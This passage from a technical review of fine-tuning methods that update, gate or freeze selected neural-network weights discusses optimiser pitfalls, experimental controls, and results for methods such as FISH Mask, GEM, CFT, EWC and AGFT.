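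A third option is to set each layer's quota from its scores. Kang and colleagues multiply the overall size of a layer's scores by their entropy, which is higher when the scores are spread evenly over many weights. This combination beat equal quotas in all six of their comparisons. On the sentiment test with Phi-2, it scored 94.4% and equal quotas scored 93.4%, but size alone scored only 92.7% and entropy alone 92.4%. It is unclear why two measures that each did worse than equal quotas should do better together. Repeated runs varied by nearly a point, so some of these differences may be noise.

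### Normalising by unit size

Scores for units larger than a single weight need a correction for size. In a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, an attention head has about 2.1 million weights and a feed-forward neuron about 12,000. If every weight had the same score, the head's total would be 171 times the neuron's. Taking the square root of the summed squares reduces this bias, but the head would still score 13 times as high.

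If the budget is a number of weights, the average score per weight is the natural way to rank units, because it shows how much score each weight in the budget contributes on average. But a large unit with a few crucial weights can still have a low average. Ranking heads only against heads, and neurons only against neurons, avoids comparing units of different sizes but requires a separate budget for each type.

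### Hard mask or soft gate

A hard mask needs a cutoff, so two weights with nearly equal scores can end up with one updated and the other frozen. A soft gate avoids the cutoff, but it needs scores that are meaningful on a scale from 0 to 1, while a hard mask needs only their order.

Konishi and colleagues measure how many standard deviations a weight's gradient lies from its layer's average, then use the tanh function to map that distance to an importance between 0 and 1. A weight whose gradient is one standard deviation away has an importance of 0.76 and a gate of 0.24, while two standard deviations give a gate of 0.04. They keep each weight's highest importance from any task so far, so its gate can never increase. They also gate the output layer by the average importance of the other weights, because otherwise the network would learn new tasks mainly by changing that layer.

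Soft gates slow changes to the weights but don't prevent them. If the updates keep pointing the same way, a weight with a gate of 0.2 moves as far in 5,000 steps as an ungated weight does in 1,000. Long training runs may therefore need a hard mask for the most important weights.

### Zeroing a gradient does not freeze a weight

The obvious way to freeze a weight is to set its gradient to zero before each step. This fails under AdamW, a common version of Adam that adds weight decay, a steady pull of every weight toward zero. PyTorch's *Source code for torch.optim.adamw* gives a rule equivalent to:

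new weight = (1 − learning rate × decay) × old weight − learning rate × m ÷ (√v + ε)

Here m and v are running averages of the gradient and the squared gradient, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The factor in the first bracket does not depend on the gradient. *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (2026) also separates out this factor.

With a learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, weight decay multiplies each weight by 0.99999 at every step. Over 10,000 steps, a weight that was supposed to be frozen at 0.80 shrinks by about 10%, to 0.72.

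Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026) report a case of this in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*. They added 32,000 vocabulary entries to an existing model to improve its handling of Indian languages. They meant to train only the new entries' weights, but the old entries' weights drifted by about 4% over 8,000 steps. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible ending for a passage, fell from 71.5% before this training to 34.0% after it. Guessing would give 25%. The drift may not explain the whole drop, since they also found that training new entries only on Indian-language text can disturb the model's English output even when the rest of the network is frozen.

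Momentum can also move a weight whose gradient is zero. *Which the Eye Fears* (2026) splits an AdamW step into three parts, which come from the stored averages, the current gradient and weight decay. Zeroing the gradient removes only the second part. If a mask changes during training and starts zeroing a gradient that had been steady, the stored averages still move the weight about nine full steps further at Adam's default settings.

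Lin and colleagues keep frozen weights fixed by computing the whole AdamW update, including weight decay, and then multiplying it by the mask. Raj and colleagues instead copy the frozen weights before each step, restore them afterwards, and check that every bit matches. That check is worth adding to any method meant to freeze weights. Whole matrices are simpler to freeze, because PyTorch skips the update for any matrix whose gradient is missing rather than zero. This doesn't work for individual weights, which share one gradient array with the rest of their matrix.

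### A soft gate must act on the update

The second mistake is to multiply the gradient by a soft gate and then pass it to Adam. Suppose the gate is a constant positive number c. The running average m becomes c × m. The running average v holds squared gradients, so it becomes c² × v, and its square root becomes c × √v. Leaving out ε, the gate cancels:

(c × m) ÷ (c × √v) = m ÷ √v

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) gives this derivation and presents the property as an advantage, since it makes step sizes independent of the scale of the loss. *Unit Scaling* (2023) notes that the property also holds when every weight has a different constant, as with a soft gate.

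If a weight has a steady gradient of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.0001, Adam moves it by 0.0001 × 0.5 ÷ 0.5 = 0.0001. A gate of 0.2 reduces the gradient to 0.1, but Adam still moves the weight by 0.0001 × 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 0.0001. Under plain gradient descent, the gate would cut the movement to a fifth.

The cancellation is not quite exact because of ε, which is normally 0.00000001. *Training nGPT* (2026) explains that ε suppresses updates when gradients are about that small or smaller. The gate has some effect in that range. A gate of exactly zero also freezes a weight that starts with no stored averages, except that weight decay still changes it. A program can therefore pass a test with a hard mask and still fail with a soft gate.

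Lowering a gate partway through training is even more misleading, because it works at first. If the gate drops from 1 to 0.2, m adjusts within a few dozen steps, but v takes thousands. With Adam's default settings and a steady gradient, the update falls to about 20% of its full size, then climbs back to 32% after 1,000 steps and 93% after 5,000.

Konishi and colleagues apply their gate to the gradient and hold it fixed during each task. That works with plain gradient descent, but with Adam the gate would largely cancel. The correct rule for AdamW is:

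new weight = old weight − gate × learning rate × (m ÷ (√v + ε) + decay × old weight)

With the gate outside the division, it no longer cancels, and a value of 0 freezes the weight completely.

### What a mask saves in memory

Adam stores m and v for each trainable weight, usually as 4-byte numbers. For a model with 7 billion weights, that takes:

7 billion × 2 × 4 bytes = 56 GB

Training 1% of the weights reduces this to:

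70 million × 2 × 4 bytes = 0.56 GB

The program must also store the positions of the selected weights, which adds 0.28 GB at 4 bytes each. If it selects whole columns of 4,096 weights instead, it stores only about 17,000 positions, which take less than 0.1 MB.

The saving depends on storing m and v only for the selected weights. Xu and Zhang do this by keeping the trainable changes in a separate sparse matrix, stored as a list of positions and a list of values. Computing a full AdamW update and then masking it fixes both coding mistakes but still uses 56 GB. Keeping a running score for every weight, as Lin and colleagues do, adds another 28 GB at 4 bytes per score.

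The weights still take 14 GB at 2 bytes each, and their gradients take another 14 GB if the program computes them all before discarding the unwanted ones. The backward pass also needs the network's intermediate signals, which Joo and colleagues say dominate memory use in modern language-model training. A mask doesn't shrink these signals much, and it leaves most of the backward computation in place. Lialin and colleagues list six methods that only select existing weights, and none of them reduces the computation in the backward pass. Freezing all the early layers could let that pass stop sooner, but equal quotas for every layer rule this out.

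### Comparison runs to plan beforehand

The most important comparison is with a random mask that selects as many weights in each layer as the scored mask does. It rules out the number of selected weights and their distribution across layers as explanations for the gain. Matching only the total is not enough, as results from Kang and colleagues illustrate. Their full method beat a random mask with equal layer quotas by about 2.5 points on average on a 1.3-billion-weight model. But when they gave their score equal quotas too, it did worse than the random mask in all six available comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.0 points. The full method's benefit may therefore come from its layer quotas, which could be tested with a random mask that uses the same quotas.

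If the scored mask changes during training, the random mask should change on the same schedule, because Joo and colleagues showed that repeatedly redrawing a random mask can itself improve training.

Comparing the masked run with full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate tests whether the mask preserves old abilities only because it makes the model change less. This comparison is especially useful for soft gates. If the gates average 0.3, the matching run trains every weight at 0.3 times the learning rate. The random-mask control for soft gates shuffles the gate values within each layer.

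Each arm of the experiment also needs its own tuned learning rate, so that one method doesn't win only because another was badly tuned. In one of Xu and Zhang's image tasks, the best rate was 0.00001 for full fine-tuning, 0.001 for training a random 1% of the weights and 0.1 for a random 0.01%. With tuned rates, a 1.3-billion-weight language model scored 70.9 on average when a random 0.1% of its weights were trained, compared with 70.8 for LoRA and 70.2 for full fine-tuning. Earlier researchers had usually treated this method, random masking, as a weak baseline.

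Giving each method the same number of trainable parameters ensures that none has an advantage from training more of them. The count should include every parameter the method trains, not just the weights it ends up changing. According to Lialin and colleagues, DiffPruning changes only 0.5% of a model's weights but trains twice as many parameters as the model contains.

Ruling out luck requires several random seeds, with a new random mask for each. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, the standard deviation across three seeds was often near 1 point and reached 1.6 for random masks. With a standard deviation of 1 point and three runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a 1-point lead is weak evidence.

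Researchers should report both retention and acquisition, because a method can improve one at the expense of the other. One version of Raj and colleagues' model gained 5.2 points on Indian-language tests and lost 1.7 on English ones, while another gained 14.6 and lost 5.4. Neither version is better on both measures, and a single average would hide the trade-off. Running each arm at several learning rates gives a curve of retention against acquisition. With a useful score, the model should retain more than it does with the random mask at the same level of acquisition.

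## Updating only selected weights to adapt a model

When the only goal is to teach a model a new task, researchers score the weights on examples of that task, train the highest-scoring ones and freeze the rest. The aim is to match the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training fewer weights, storing less or computing less. Several methods achieve this, but training randomly chosen weights often does too if the learning rate is high enough, which makes it harder to tell what the scores contribute.

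### Fixed masks from the Fisher

In 2021, Sung and colleagues set the pattern for later work with the FISH Mask. It selects the weights with the highest diagonal Fisher information on the new task and stays fixed throughout training. A classification task also needs a new output layer, whose weights are still random during scoring. The method computes the scores through this random layer and always trains the layer. Scoring on 32 examples worked as well as scoring on many more.

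On the GLUE language tests, training the 0.5% of BERT's weights chosen by the FISH Mask gave an average score of 82.6, compared with 82.5 for full fine-tuning and 76.8 for a random 0.5%. Storing the 1.65 million changed weights and their positions takes about 13 MB per task, while a full copy of the model takes 1.3 GB. With 0.08% of the weights, the FISH Mask averaged 81.3, but BitFit, which trains the biases and doesn't need to rank weights, reached 81.2 with the same number of weights.

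A fixed mask suits fine-tuning better than training from scratch. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Sung and colleagues trained an image classifier from scratch while updating 0.5% of its weights. It reached 78.5% accuracy with a fixed mask and 90.5% when they recomputed the mask every epoch (one pass through the training data), compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. A mask can also change by freezing more weights as training goes on. Reinforcement learning tends to leave most weights nearly unchanged even without a mask.

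### Scores relative to the weight or to its usual input

GEM, the method of Kang and colleagues described earlier, divides each weight's gradient by the weight and gives each layer its own quota. They compared it with random masks, with masks of the largest gradients, and with LoRA and AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that reallocates its trainable parameters during training. The averages over seven language tasks were:

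| Method | Share trained | OPT, 125 million weights | OPT, 1.3 billion | Phi-2, 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 67.2 | 77.0 | 85.3 |
| LoRA | 0.09–0.24% | 67.0 | 76.5 | 82.9 |
| AdaLoRA | 0.13–0.25% | 67.2 | 76.5 | 84.6 |
| Largest gradients | 0.1% | 64.4 | 71.4 | 83.4 |
| Random mask | 0.1% | 66.3 | 75.0 | 84.2 |
| GEM | 0.1% | 68.9 | 77.5 | 85.5 |

GEM beat the random mask by 2.6, 2.5 and 1.3 points. Its lead averaged 2.7 points on the five tasks with 1,000 or fewer training examples, and 0.6 points on the two with more. The lead was also small on school mathematics problems, where Phi-2 scored 48.8% with GEM and 48.0% with a random mask. On short programming problems, it scored 43.6% with GEM and 40.2% with a random mask, though the test had only 200 problems.

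Yang and colleagues' growth-driven method selects weights without using gradients, favouring those whose inputs are larger on the new task than in pretraining. Their main test was VTAB-1k, a set of 19 image-classification tasks with 1,000 training images each. Their method averaged 75.04%, compared with 75.18% for GPS, the gradient-based method it imitates, and 65.57% for full fine-tuning. On five datasets of look-alike categories, such as bird species and car models, growth-driven selection scored 92.07%, 0.29 points more than GPS.

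So a score that needs no backward pass can match one that does. But the details of the score made little difference. Accuracy on VTAB-1k was 74.76% without the comparison to pretraining data, and 74.43% when ranking by input size alone. Yang and colleagues did not include a random mask, so the results don't show that any of these scores was necessary.

Their method also picked over 97% of the same weights when they changed the random seed or used only 5% of the data, while the overlap for GPS fell by 20 to 30 points. This makes the selection easier to reproduce but not better, since GPS was just as accurate.

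### Choosing whole heads and blocks

In *Adaptation Circuits for Compute-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, Kialy and Ben-Artzi (2026) select much larger units. Their main model is a vision transformer with 86 million weights in 12 layers. Each layer has 12 attention heads and one feed-forward block, which gives 156 units to choose from. Their method, Circuit Fine-Tuning (CFT), uses a score from research into circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a particular computation.

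The score is a refined form of the attribution patching described earlier. CFT runs the network on an image and on a copy with its 16-by-16-pixel patches shuffled. For each unit, it multiplies the difference between the unit's two outputs by the gradient averaged over 12 blends of the two images. Averaging corrects the overshoot from using a single gradient. In the earlier example, replacing a neuron's output of 1.2 with zero lowered the loss by 0.72, but attribution patching estimated 1.44. As the output drops to zero, the gradient falls steadily from 1.2 to 0, so its average is 0.6, and 1.2 × 0.6 gives the correct 0.72.

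Computing a gradient requires a final number to differentiate, but the new task has no output layer yet. Kialy and Ben-Artzi attach a temporary one, which they call a probe, with random weights very close to zero. They compare the log-probability of the correct class with those of the others and differentiate the resulting number. After scoring, they discard the probe.

To select units, CFT averages the size of each unit's score over 32 images and divides by the number of weights in the unit. It takes the highest-scoring head in every layer, then adds the highest-scoring remaining units until it reaches a limit of 8% to 19% of the model. It then trains the selected units along with a new output layer.

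On VTAB-1k, CFT averaged 73.6% accuracy. SPT, the best of six baselines, selects weights by gradient sensitivity and scored 73.7%. CFT reached its best result after 24 epochs on average, while the baselines took 35 to 72. Each task had a single run. Kialy and Ben-Artzi treat the accuracies as equal and claim an advantage in speed.

Some of that speed comes from the training schedule. CFT's learning rate declined over 35 epochs, but the baselines used published schedules meant for 100, so they were only about a third of the way through at epoch 35. After 10 epochs, CFT led full fine-tuning by 14.4 points. Kialy and Ben-Artzi then reran six of the tasks with schedules of 10 to 35 epochs and new learning rates for the baselines. In these runs, CFT led full fine-tuning by 0.7 points at 10 epochs. The two comparisons cover different sets of tasks, but the schedule and learning rate probably explain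 most of the original gap. CFT still beat the best baseline by 0.7 to 1.0 points at every schedule length.

CFT also trains far more weights than the baselines that select or add only a few, which could partly explain its speed. Raising the number of trained weights in three of these baselines to about 16% of the model improved GPS by up to 3.1 points, but CFT still beat all three by 1.5 to 4.1 points.

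The method has had limited testing elsewhere. After five epochs of training on mammograms, it had the highest F1 score on two of three image models and tied for the highest on the third. On Gemma 3, a 4-billion-weight model that handles images and text, CFT classified 71.3% of bird photographs correctly, compared with 68.3% for LoRA and 68.0% for full fine-tuning. That test used one dataset and one reported learning rate per method.

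### Fewer trained weights, but not less computation

Kialy and Ben-Artzi also measured the resources each method uses to run. Like LoRA, two other baselines, SSF and Pro-VPT, train added parameters instead of selecting existing weights. SSF rescales and shifts the network's internal signals, and Pro-VPT adds trainable vectors to its input. The table gives the VTAB-1k results, using the best checkpoint for each task.

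| Method | Share trained | Time per epoch, relative to full fine-tuning | Epochs to best result | Total minutes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 1.00 | 48 | 3.0 | 63.6% |
| Pro-VPT | 0.1% | 1.69 | 67 | 7.0 | 70.6% |
| GPS | 0.3% | 1.01 | 65 | 4.2 | 73.3% |
| SSF | 0.3% | 0.91 | 70 | 3.9 | 71.5% |
| LoRA | 0.4% | 0.74 | 35 | 1.6 | 69.9% |
| SPT | 1.2% | 1.06 | 72 | 4.7 | 73.7% |
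| CFT | 17% | 0.77 | 24 | 1.2 | 73.6% |

GPS trains 0.3% of the weights but takes 1.01 times as long per epoch as full fine-tuning, while CFT trains 17% and takes 0.77 times as long. A training step has three parts that need roughly equal amounts of arithmetic: running the network forward, passing gradients back through its signals, and computing gradients for its weights. Freezing whole matrices skips most of the third part, so it can't save much more than a third of the arithmetic. LoRA and SSF come close to that limit, using 68% of the arithmetic of full fine-tuning. GPS misses this saving because its trainable weights are scattered across every matrix, so it computes all the gradients and then discards 99.7% of them.

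CFT's total includes 5.2 seconds for scoring, about as long as two epochs of training. The totals leave out the search for good settings, which for CFT included choosing a learning rate, regularisation and budget for each task. CFT doesn't save memory either, since its scoring step peaks at 24.8 GB, compared with 21.7 GB for full fine-tuning.

### What the circuit score measures

Kialy and Ben-Artzi compared CFT's selection with a random selection of units at the same budget, using a subset of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. CFT reached 90.4% and the random selection 79.8%. When they gave the probe ordinary-sized random weights instead of near-zero ones, CFT reached 86.1% and the random selection 79.2%. The probe doesn't affect a random selection, so the 0.6-point difference between the two random results is presumably noise.

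A gap of 10.6 points is too large to be luck, but the score may not explain all of it. CFT always selects at least one head in every layer, and a random selection without this rule could leave some layers entirely frozen. Kialy and Ben-Artzi also don't report a separate learning-rate search for the random selections. A random selection with the same number of heads and blocks in each layer, and a separately tuned learning rate, would test the score more directly.

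In another test, on bird photographs with a different image model, training the 5% of weights that CFT selected gave 79.1% accuracy after five epochs, while training the other 95% gave 77.4%. This shows that the selected weights are enough for quick adaptation, though other selections of 5% might do just as well.

Other checks suggest that CFT does not find one set of units that the task needs. When Kialy and Ben-Artzi drew a second random probe, the units it selected overlapped with the first selection by only 26% to 38% (the number of units in both sets divided by the number in either). Random sets overlapped by 10% to 16%. Replacing the gradient with a random direction gave an overlap of 23% to 42%, about the same as changing the probe. Yet accuracy hardly depended on the probe, since averaging the scores from ten probes changed it by at most 0.1 points.

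The score depends on the gradient as well as on how much a unit's output changes when the image is shuffled. Rankings by the output change alone had correlations of only −0.12 to 0.33 with CFT's rankings. But because the probe is untrained, the gradient can't reflect what a trained output layer would use, so Kialy and Ben-Artzi call the score a practical selection rule and don't interpret the individual units.

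CFT and GPS also choose almost unrelated sets of weights. When each selected 1% of the model, their choices overlapped by 0.6%, compared with 0.5% expected by chance. Both methods scored over 73% on VTAB-1k, so many different selections can work well for adaptation.

### Random masks with larger learning rates

Xu and Zhang randomly chose which weights to update instead of using a score. They fine-tuned OPT language models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion weights on 11 tasks, using 1,000 training examples per task. They updated between 0.001% and 10% of the weights, all in two of the matrices in each attention layer. For every method, they tried learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.1.

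Random masks matched full fine-tuning and LoRA, but the sparser ones needed much higher learning rates, as in the image task described earlier. The pattern is clearest for the largest model on SST-2, a test of judging whether a film review is positive:

| Share trained | Best learning rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.000001 | 94.9% |
| 10% | 0.00001 | 95.3% |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 95.0% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 95.1% |
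| 0.01% | 0.01 | 94.8% |
| 0.001% | 0.1 | 95.1% |

Over all 11 tasks, the 13-billion-weight model averaged 76.1 when only a random 0.01% of its weights were trained, 75.9 with LoRA and 75.8 with full fine-tuning. The result also held on four tasks for Llama 2, a 7-billion-weight model. Llama 2 needed a finer search for good learning rates, and its sparsest masks worked best at 0.05.

Xu and Zhang explain the higher rates by analysing linear regression. Plain gradient descent is stable only if the learning rate is below a limit:

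highest stable learning rate = 2 ÷ largest curvature of the loss

Curvature is how quickly the gradient changes as the weights move. With a random mask, the largest curvature shrinks roughly in proportion to the share of weights trained, so training a tenth of the weights allows a learning rate about ten times higher. The higher rate is also necessary, because the few trainable weights have to move further to produce the same change in the output. When Xu and Zhang kept the rate low but trained for longer, accuracy on SST-2 kept rising, which suggests that the masked model could learn the task but was learning it slowly.

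These tasks were fairly easy and had little data. With the full training set for MultiRC, a reading-comprehension test, the 1.3-billion-weight model scored 81.2% with full fine-tuning, 80.1% when a random 0.1% of its weights were trained, and 72.2% when a random 0.001% were trained. Xu and Zhang don't recommend random masking as the best method, and expect it to struggle on harder tasks.

Scattering the trainable weights also helped. Training 0.001% of the largest model's weights gave an average score of 75.2 when single weights were chosen at random, compared with 71.5 for whole columns. The gap was mostly smaller when more weights were trained.

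### How the learning rate can flatter a score

If researchers use the same low learning rate for a scored mask and a random mask, the scored mask can perform better just because it learns faster. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs, of which ten have size 10 and the rest have size 1, and training needs to raise its output by 1. A gradient-based score selects the ten weights with large inputs, and each has to change by 0.01. A random mask of ten weights will most likely select only weights with small inputs, so each has to change by 0.1.

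Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step, as long as the gradient keeps the same direction. At a learning rate of 0.0001, the weights in the scored mask reach their final values in 100 steps, while those in the random mask need 1,000. If training stops after 200 steps, the weights in the random mask have moved only a fifth of the way, and the mask looks like a poor choice. At a learning rate of 0.001, these weights would have reached their final values in 100 steps.

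The FISH Mask results are open to this objection. Sung and colleagues tried learning rates only up to 0.0001. When Xu and Zhang trained a random 0.5% of the weights, the best rate was above 0.0001 on five of 11 tasks for their smallest model and four of 11 for the next smallest. Their models and tasks were different, so this doesn't prove that the FISH comparison was unfair, but the pattern of the FISH results is consistent with the objection. Three of the smaller datasets account for 4.7 of the 5.8 points by which the FISH Mask beat the random mask, and training for a fixed seven epochs gives small datasets few training steps. On one other small dataset, however, the random mask did better.

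Kang and colleagues replied to Xu and Zhang, arguing that random masking is fundamentally limited because it ignores how important each weight is. Their comparison largely rules out the possibility that random masks did worse than GEM only because the learning rate was too low. They searched rates up to 0.05 for every method, and the best rates were between 0.001 and 0.05 for random masks and between 0.00001 and 0.0005 for GEM. In three of 21 cases, the random mask did best at the highest rate they tried, so an even higher rate might have narrowed the gap slightly.

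GEM's advantage of 1.3 to 2.6 points over random masks therefore looks real, but it comes from the whole method rather than its score alone. That score did worse than a random mask when both had equal layer quotas (see the previous section). Masks that selected the weights with the largest gradients also lost to random masks on all three models, which agrees with Ilin and colleagues' arithmetic results. Because the FISH Mask ranks weights by their squared gradients, this is further reason to doubt that it would keep its 5.8-point lead over a well-tuned random mask.

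Kialy and Ben-Artzi tuned the learning rate for each baseline on each task, so CFT's matched-budget comparisons with GPS, SPT and LoRA are sound in this respect. The comparison with random units did not include this tuning. However, masks that cover more than a tenth of a model shouldn't need much higher learning rates, so uneven coverage of the layers may be the more likely problem in that comparison.

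### Giving low-scoring weights more training

Some researchers reverse the policy and give low-scoring weights more training than high-scoring ones. *No Parameters Left Behind* (2022) starts from the fact that pruning can remove many low-scoring weights with little harm. The usual conclusion is that these weights are redundant. The paper proposes instead that they are undertrained and would become useful with more training. Its method, SAGE, keeps every weight trainable but adjusts each one's learning rate:

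weight's learning rate = base rate × (|current score − average score| + ε) ÷ (average score + ε)

The score is the absolute value of the weight times its gradient, the average is a running average of that score, and ε is a small constant. If two weights have average scores of 0.1 and 1.0, and each one's current score differs from its average by 0.05, the first trains at about half the base rate and the second at about a twentieth. Because this difference is in the numerator, weights whose scores are still changing train faster. But if the fluctuations are proportional to the scores, both weights get the same rate and the policy has no effect.

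In *Efficiently Harnessing Parameter Importance for Better Training*, Li, Xu and colleagues compared SAGE with two other ways of balancing the weights' contributions. Intra-Distillation runs each input through the network several times with different parts randomly switched off, and penalises disagreement between the outputs. Their own method, Weighted Freezing, draws a new random mask at every step to choose which weights to freeze, and is meant to freeze high-scoring weights more often. It scores weights by magnitude, so it needs no stored averages or extra runs through the network.

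A multilingual model was fine-tuned on English examples and tested in other languages. On XNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, standard training scored 76.4%, Intra-Distillation 78.1%, SAGE 78.4% and Weighted Freezing 79.1%. On PAWS-X, which tests whether two sentences mean the same thing, scores ranged only from 87.6% for standard training to 88.6% for Intra-Distillation. For German-to-English translation, Weighted Freezing raised the BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 32.75 to 33.30. SAGE reached 33.24 but did slightly worse than standard training on two of three English classification tasks.

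These gains are weak evidence for the policy. In translation, Weighted Freezing helped only when it ranked weights by magnitude. It scored 32.74 with the Fisher, the same as standard training, and 32.18 with weight times gradient. The paper's description of the method is also inconsistent. Important weights are more likely to be frozen according to the text, but less likely according to the printed algorithm. If the smallest weight is 0 and the largest is 1, a weight of 0.02 would train at 98% of steps according to the text and at 2% according to the algorithm.

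Li and colleagues also didn't test a mask that skips the same share of updates at random. Joo and colleagues found that skipping a random half of the updates at each step improved training without scoring the weights, so the benefit of Weighted Freezing may come from its randomness rather than from favouring low-scoring weights.

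## Freezing selected weights to keep old abilities

To keep a model from losing old abilities while it learns a new task, researchers score each weight by its importance to the old task and limit how much the highest-scoring weights can change. Some methods penalise changes to these weights, and others shrink or block their updates. Scoring usually helps, but lowering the learning rate or freezing randomly chosen weights also preserves a good deal of the old abilities.

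### Elastic weight consolidation

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced earlier, is the origin of most of these methods. It trains every weight, using this loss:

loss = new-task loss + (λ ÷ 2) × sum over weights of [Fisher × (weight − old weight)²]

The Fisher term is each weight's diagonal entry in the Fisher information matrix for the old task. The old weight is its value after learning that task, and λ sets the overall strength of the penalty. Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, one for each weight.

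The two weights in the earlier example neuron had true Fisher scores of 4 and 0.25. Suppose λ is 1 and the new task pushes both weights with a steady gradient of 1. Each weight moves until the spring's pull, λ × Fisher × distance, also equals 1. The first weight stops after moving 0.25 and the second after moving 4.

The formula comes from treating the result of the old task as a prior belief about the weights. EWC approximates that belief with a bell curve around each weight's old value, and the curve is narrower for weights with higher Fisher scores. This approximation ignores interactions between weights and is reliable only near the old values. The method therefore depends on the new task having a good solution close to the old one, which is likely in a large network.

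Kirkpatrick and colleagues checked the scores by adding random noise to the weights of a network trained on one Atari game. The network tolerated noise better when most of it fell on weights with low Fisher scores than when it was spread evenly, so the scores are informative. However, noise restricted to changes that should have had no effect, according to the Fisher, did as much harm as noise that favoured low-scoring weights. They concluded that the method understates the uncertainty about which weights are unimportant. This may be why one network trained on ten games with EWC scored lower than ten separate networks did.

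*Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) identifies another weakness. Examples the model has learned well contribute almost nothing to the scores meant to protect them. In a classifier's output layer, the empirical Fisher is proportional to (probability − label)², where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. As the probability the model gives the correct class rises from 0.6 to 0.99, this factor falls from 0.16 to 0.0001. The true Fisher has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its factor falls from 0.24 to 0.0099.

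Their remedy is to reverse the sign of the model's raw class scores while computing importance. This turns a confident correct prediction into a confident wrong one, which produces a large gradient. They report that this clearly beats ordinary EWC. If every importance score shrank by the same proportion, a larger penalty strength λ would fix the problem just as well. The reversal should matter more when confidence varies across examples, because a few badly learned examples can then determine which weights rank as most important.

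### Choosing the strength of the penalty

The best λ depends on the scale of the Fisher scores, which varies with the model, the data and the code. Van de Ven found that different ways of computing the Fisher needed very different values of λ, and advises against copying λ from another paper. EWC is a common baseline in studies of newer methods, so a bad choice of λ can make those methods look better than they are. *Stability-Plasticity Balance via Singular-Vector Selection in LLM Continual Learning* (2026), for example, sets λ to 0.5 for its EWC baseline.

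Useful values of λ can be far larger. In *Full-Parameter Continual Pretraining of Gemma2*, Šliogeris, Daniušis and Nakvosas (2025) trained all the weights of a 2-billion-weight language model on Lithuanian web text. They computed the Fisher on MMLU, a set of English exam questions, and tried values of λ from 0 to a trillion. Average accuracy on seven English benchmarks fell sharply without the penalty, but with it the model kept its English abilities on all seven and improved on the Lithuanian versions of five. The model kept its ability at school mathematics when λ was above a million. Values above about 100 billion left it almost unchanged by the training.

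This shows that EWC can work in a language model, but Šliogeris and colleagues did not try an equal penalty on every weight, so it is unclear whether the Fisher scores were responsible. MMLU was also one of the seven benchmarks, so the English results were not entirely separate from the data used to compute those scores.

### Selective parameter update

In *Overcoming Generic Knowledge Loss with Selective Parameter Update* (2023), Zhang, Janson and colleagues tried to preserve old abilities by training only weights that mattered to the new task. They used CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Their method, SPU, ranks weights by their average gradient on the new task and trains the top 10% in the first feed-forward matrix of each block. These weights make up about 3% of the model. SPU also replays stored examples from earlier tasks in the sequence.

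Across six image datasets, SPU raised average accuracy on the new tasks by 21.3 points and lost 0.9 points on ImageNet, the measure of the model's old abilities. Full fine-tuning with the same replay gained 18.5 points and lost 17.6. A random mask the same size as SPU's gained 17.7 points and lost only 0.04. The gradient score therefore helped the model learn the new tasks, while limiting the number of trainable weights preserved its old abilities. When Zhang, Janson and colleagues cut the scored mask to 1% of the same matrices, it also gained 17.7 points but lost 1.1, so the random mask preserved more for the same gain on new tasks.

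### Gating updates by LRP score

In May 2026, Liu and colleagues returned to scoring weights on the old tasks, using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead of Fisher information. Their method, attribution-guided fine-tuning (AGFT), first trains a separate copy of the model on each task. It then computes LRP scores on examples that the copy answers correctly, takes a logarithm to compress the scores, and divides the results by the largest in the matrix. If the largest LRP score is 10, scores of 0.1, 1 and 10 become 0.04, 0.29 and 1. A weight's importance to the task is the average of its highest scores across the examples.

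When the model trains on the next task in the sequence, each weight gets a soft gate:

gate = 1 − highest importance on any earlier task

Negative importances count as zero. A weight with importances of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 on three earlier tasks has a gate of 0.3, which is one minus the largest importance. Averaging the importances would have given a gate of 0.67 and left the second task poorly protected. Like the gates of Konishi and colleagues, these gates can only close further, which leaves less freedom to learn later tasks.

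The scores also come from the separate copies, not from the model that AGFT is protecting. Liu and colleagues found that the important weights for two tasks overlapped much more after sequential training than after separate training. So at least some important weights must differ between the two kinds of training, and the gates may protect weights that the sequentially trained model does not rely on.

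They tested AGFT on Concept-1K, a sequence of ten tasks that teach new concepts, and on seven tasks from TRACE, including summarising meetings and completing code. The average scores were:

| Method | Concept-1K, Llama 3.2 (3 billion weights) | Concept-1K, GPT-2 | TRACE, Llama 3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sequential training | 13.75 | 5.87 | 36.45 |
| EWC | 13.33 | 0.10 | 22.68 |
| Replay of old examples | 13.58 | 7.57 | 33.36 |
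| Lower layers frozen | 13.37 | 6.17 | 33.05 |
| AGFT | 16.35 | 7.92 | 41.99 |

AGFT had the best average each time, but the paper overstates its GPT-2 result. According to the text, AGFT was best on nine of the ten tasks, but the results table shows it best on five and tied with replay on a sixth. On TRACE, two of the seven tasks account for about four-fifths of AGFT's lead over plain sequential training.

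The cause of the improvement is also uncertain. On Concept-1K with Llama, AGFT beat sequential training by 4.5 points on the first task, as expected if it reduced forgetting. But it also led by 1.7 points on the last task, which the model couldn't have forgotten because no training followed it. Restraining updates to protect old tasks shouldn't directly improve learning of a new one, so some of the benefit may come from smaller updates in general. Liu and colleagues don't report a random-mask control, a run with shuffled gates or a comparison with a lower learning rate.

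The paper also doesn't name the optimiser. Its gate multiplies the gradient, and Adam would largely cancel that scaling, as explained earlier. If the LoRA adapters on Llama were trained with Adam, as is usual, the gates would have done little and the gains would need another explanation.

### A frozen neuron can still change its output

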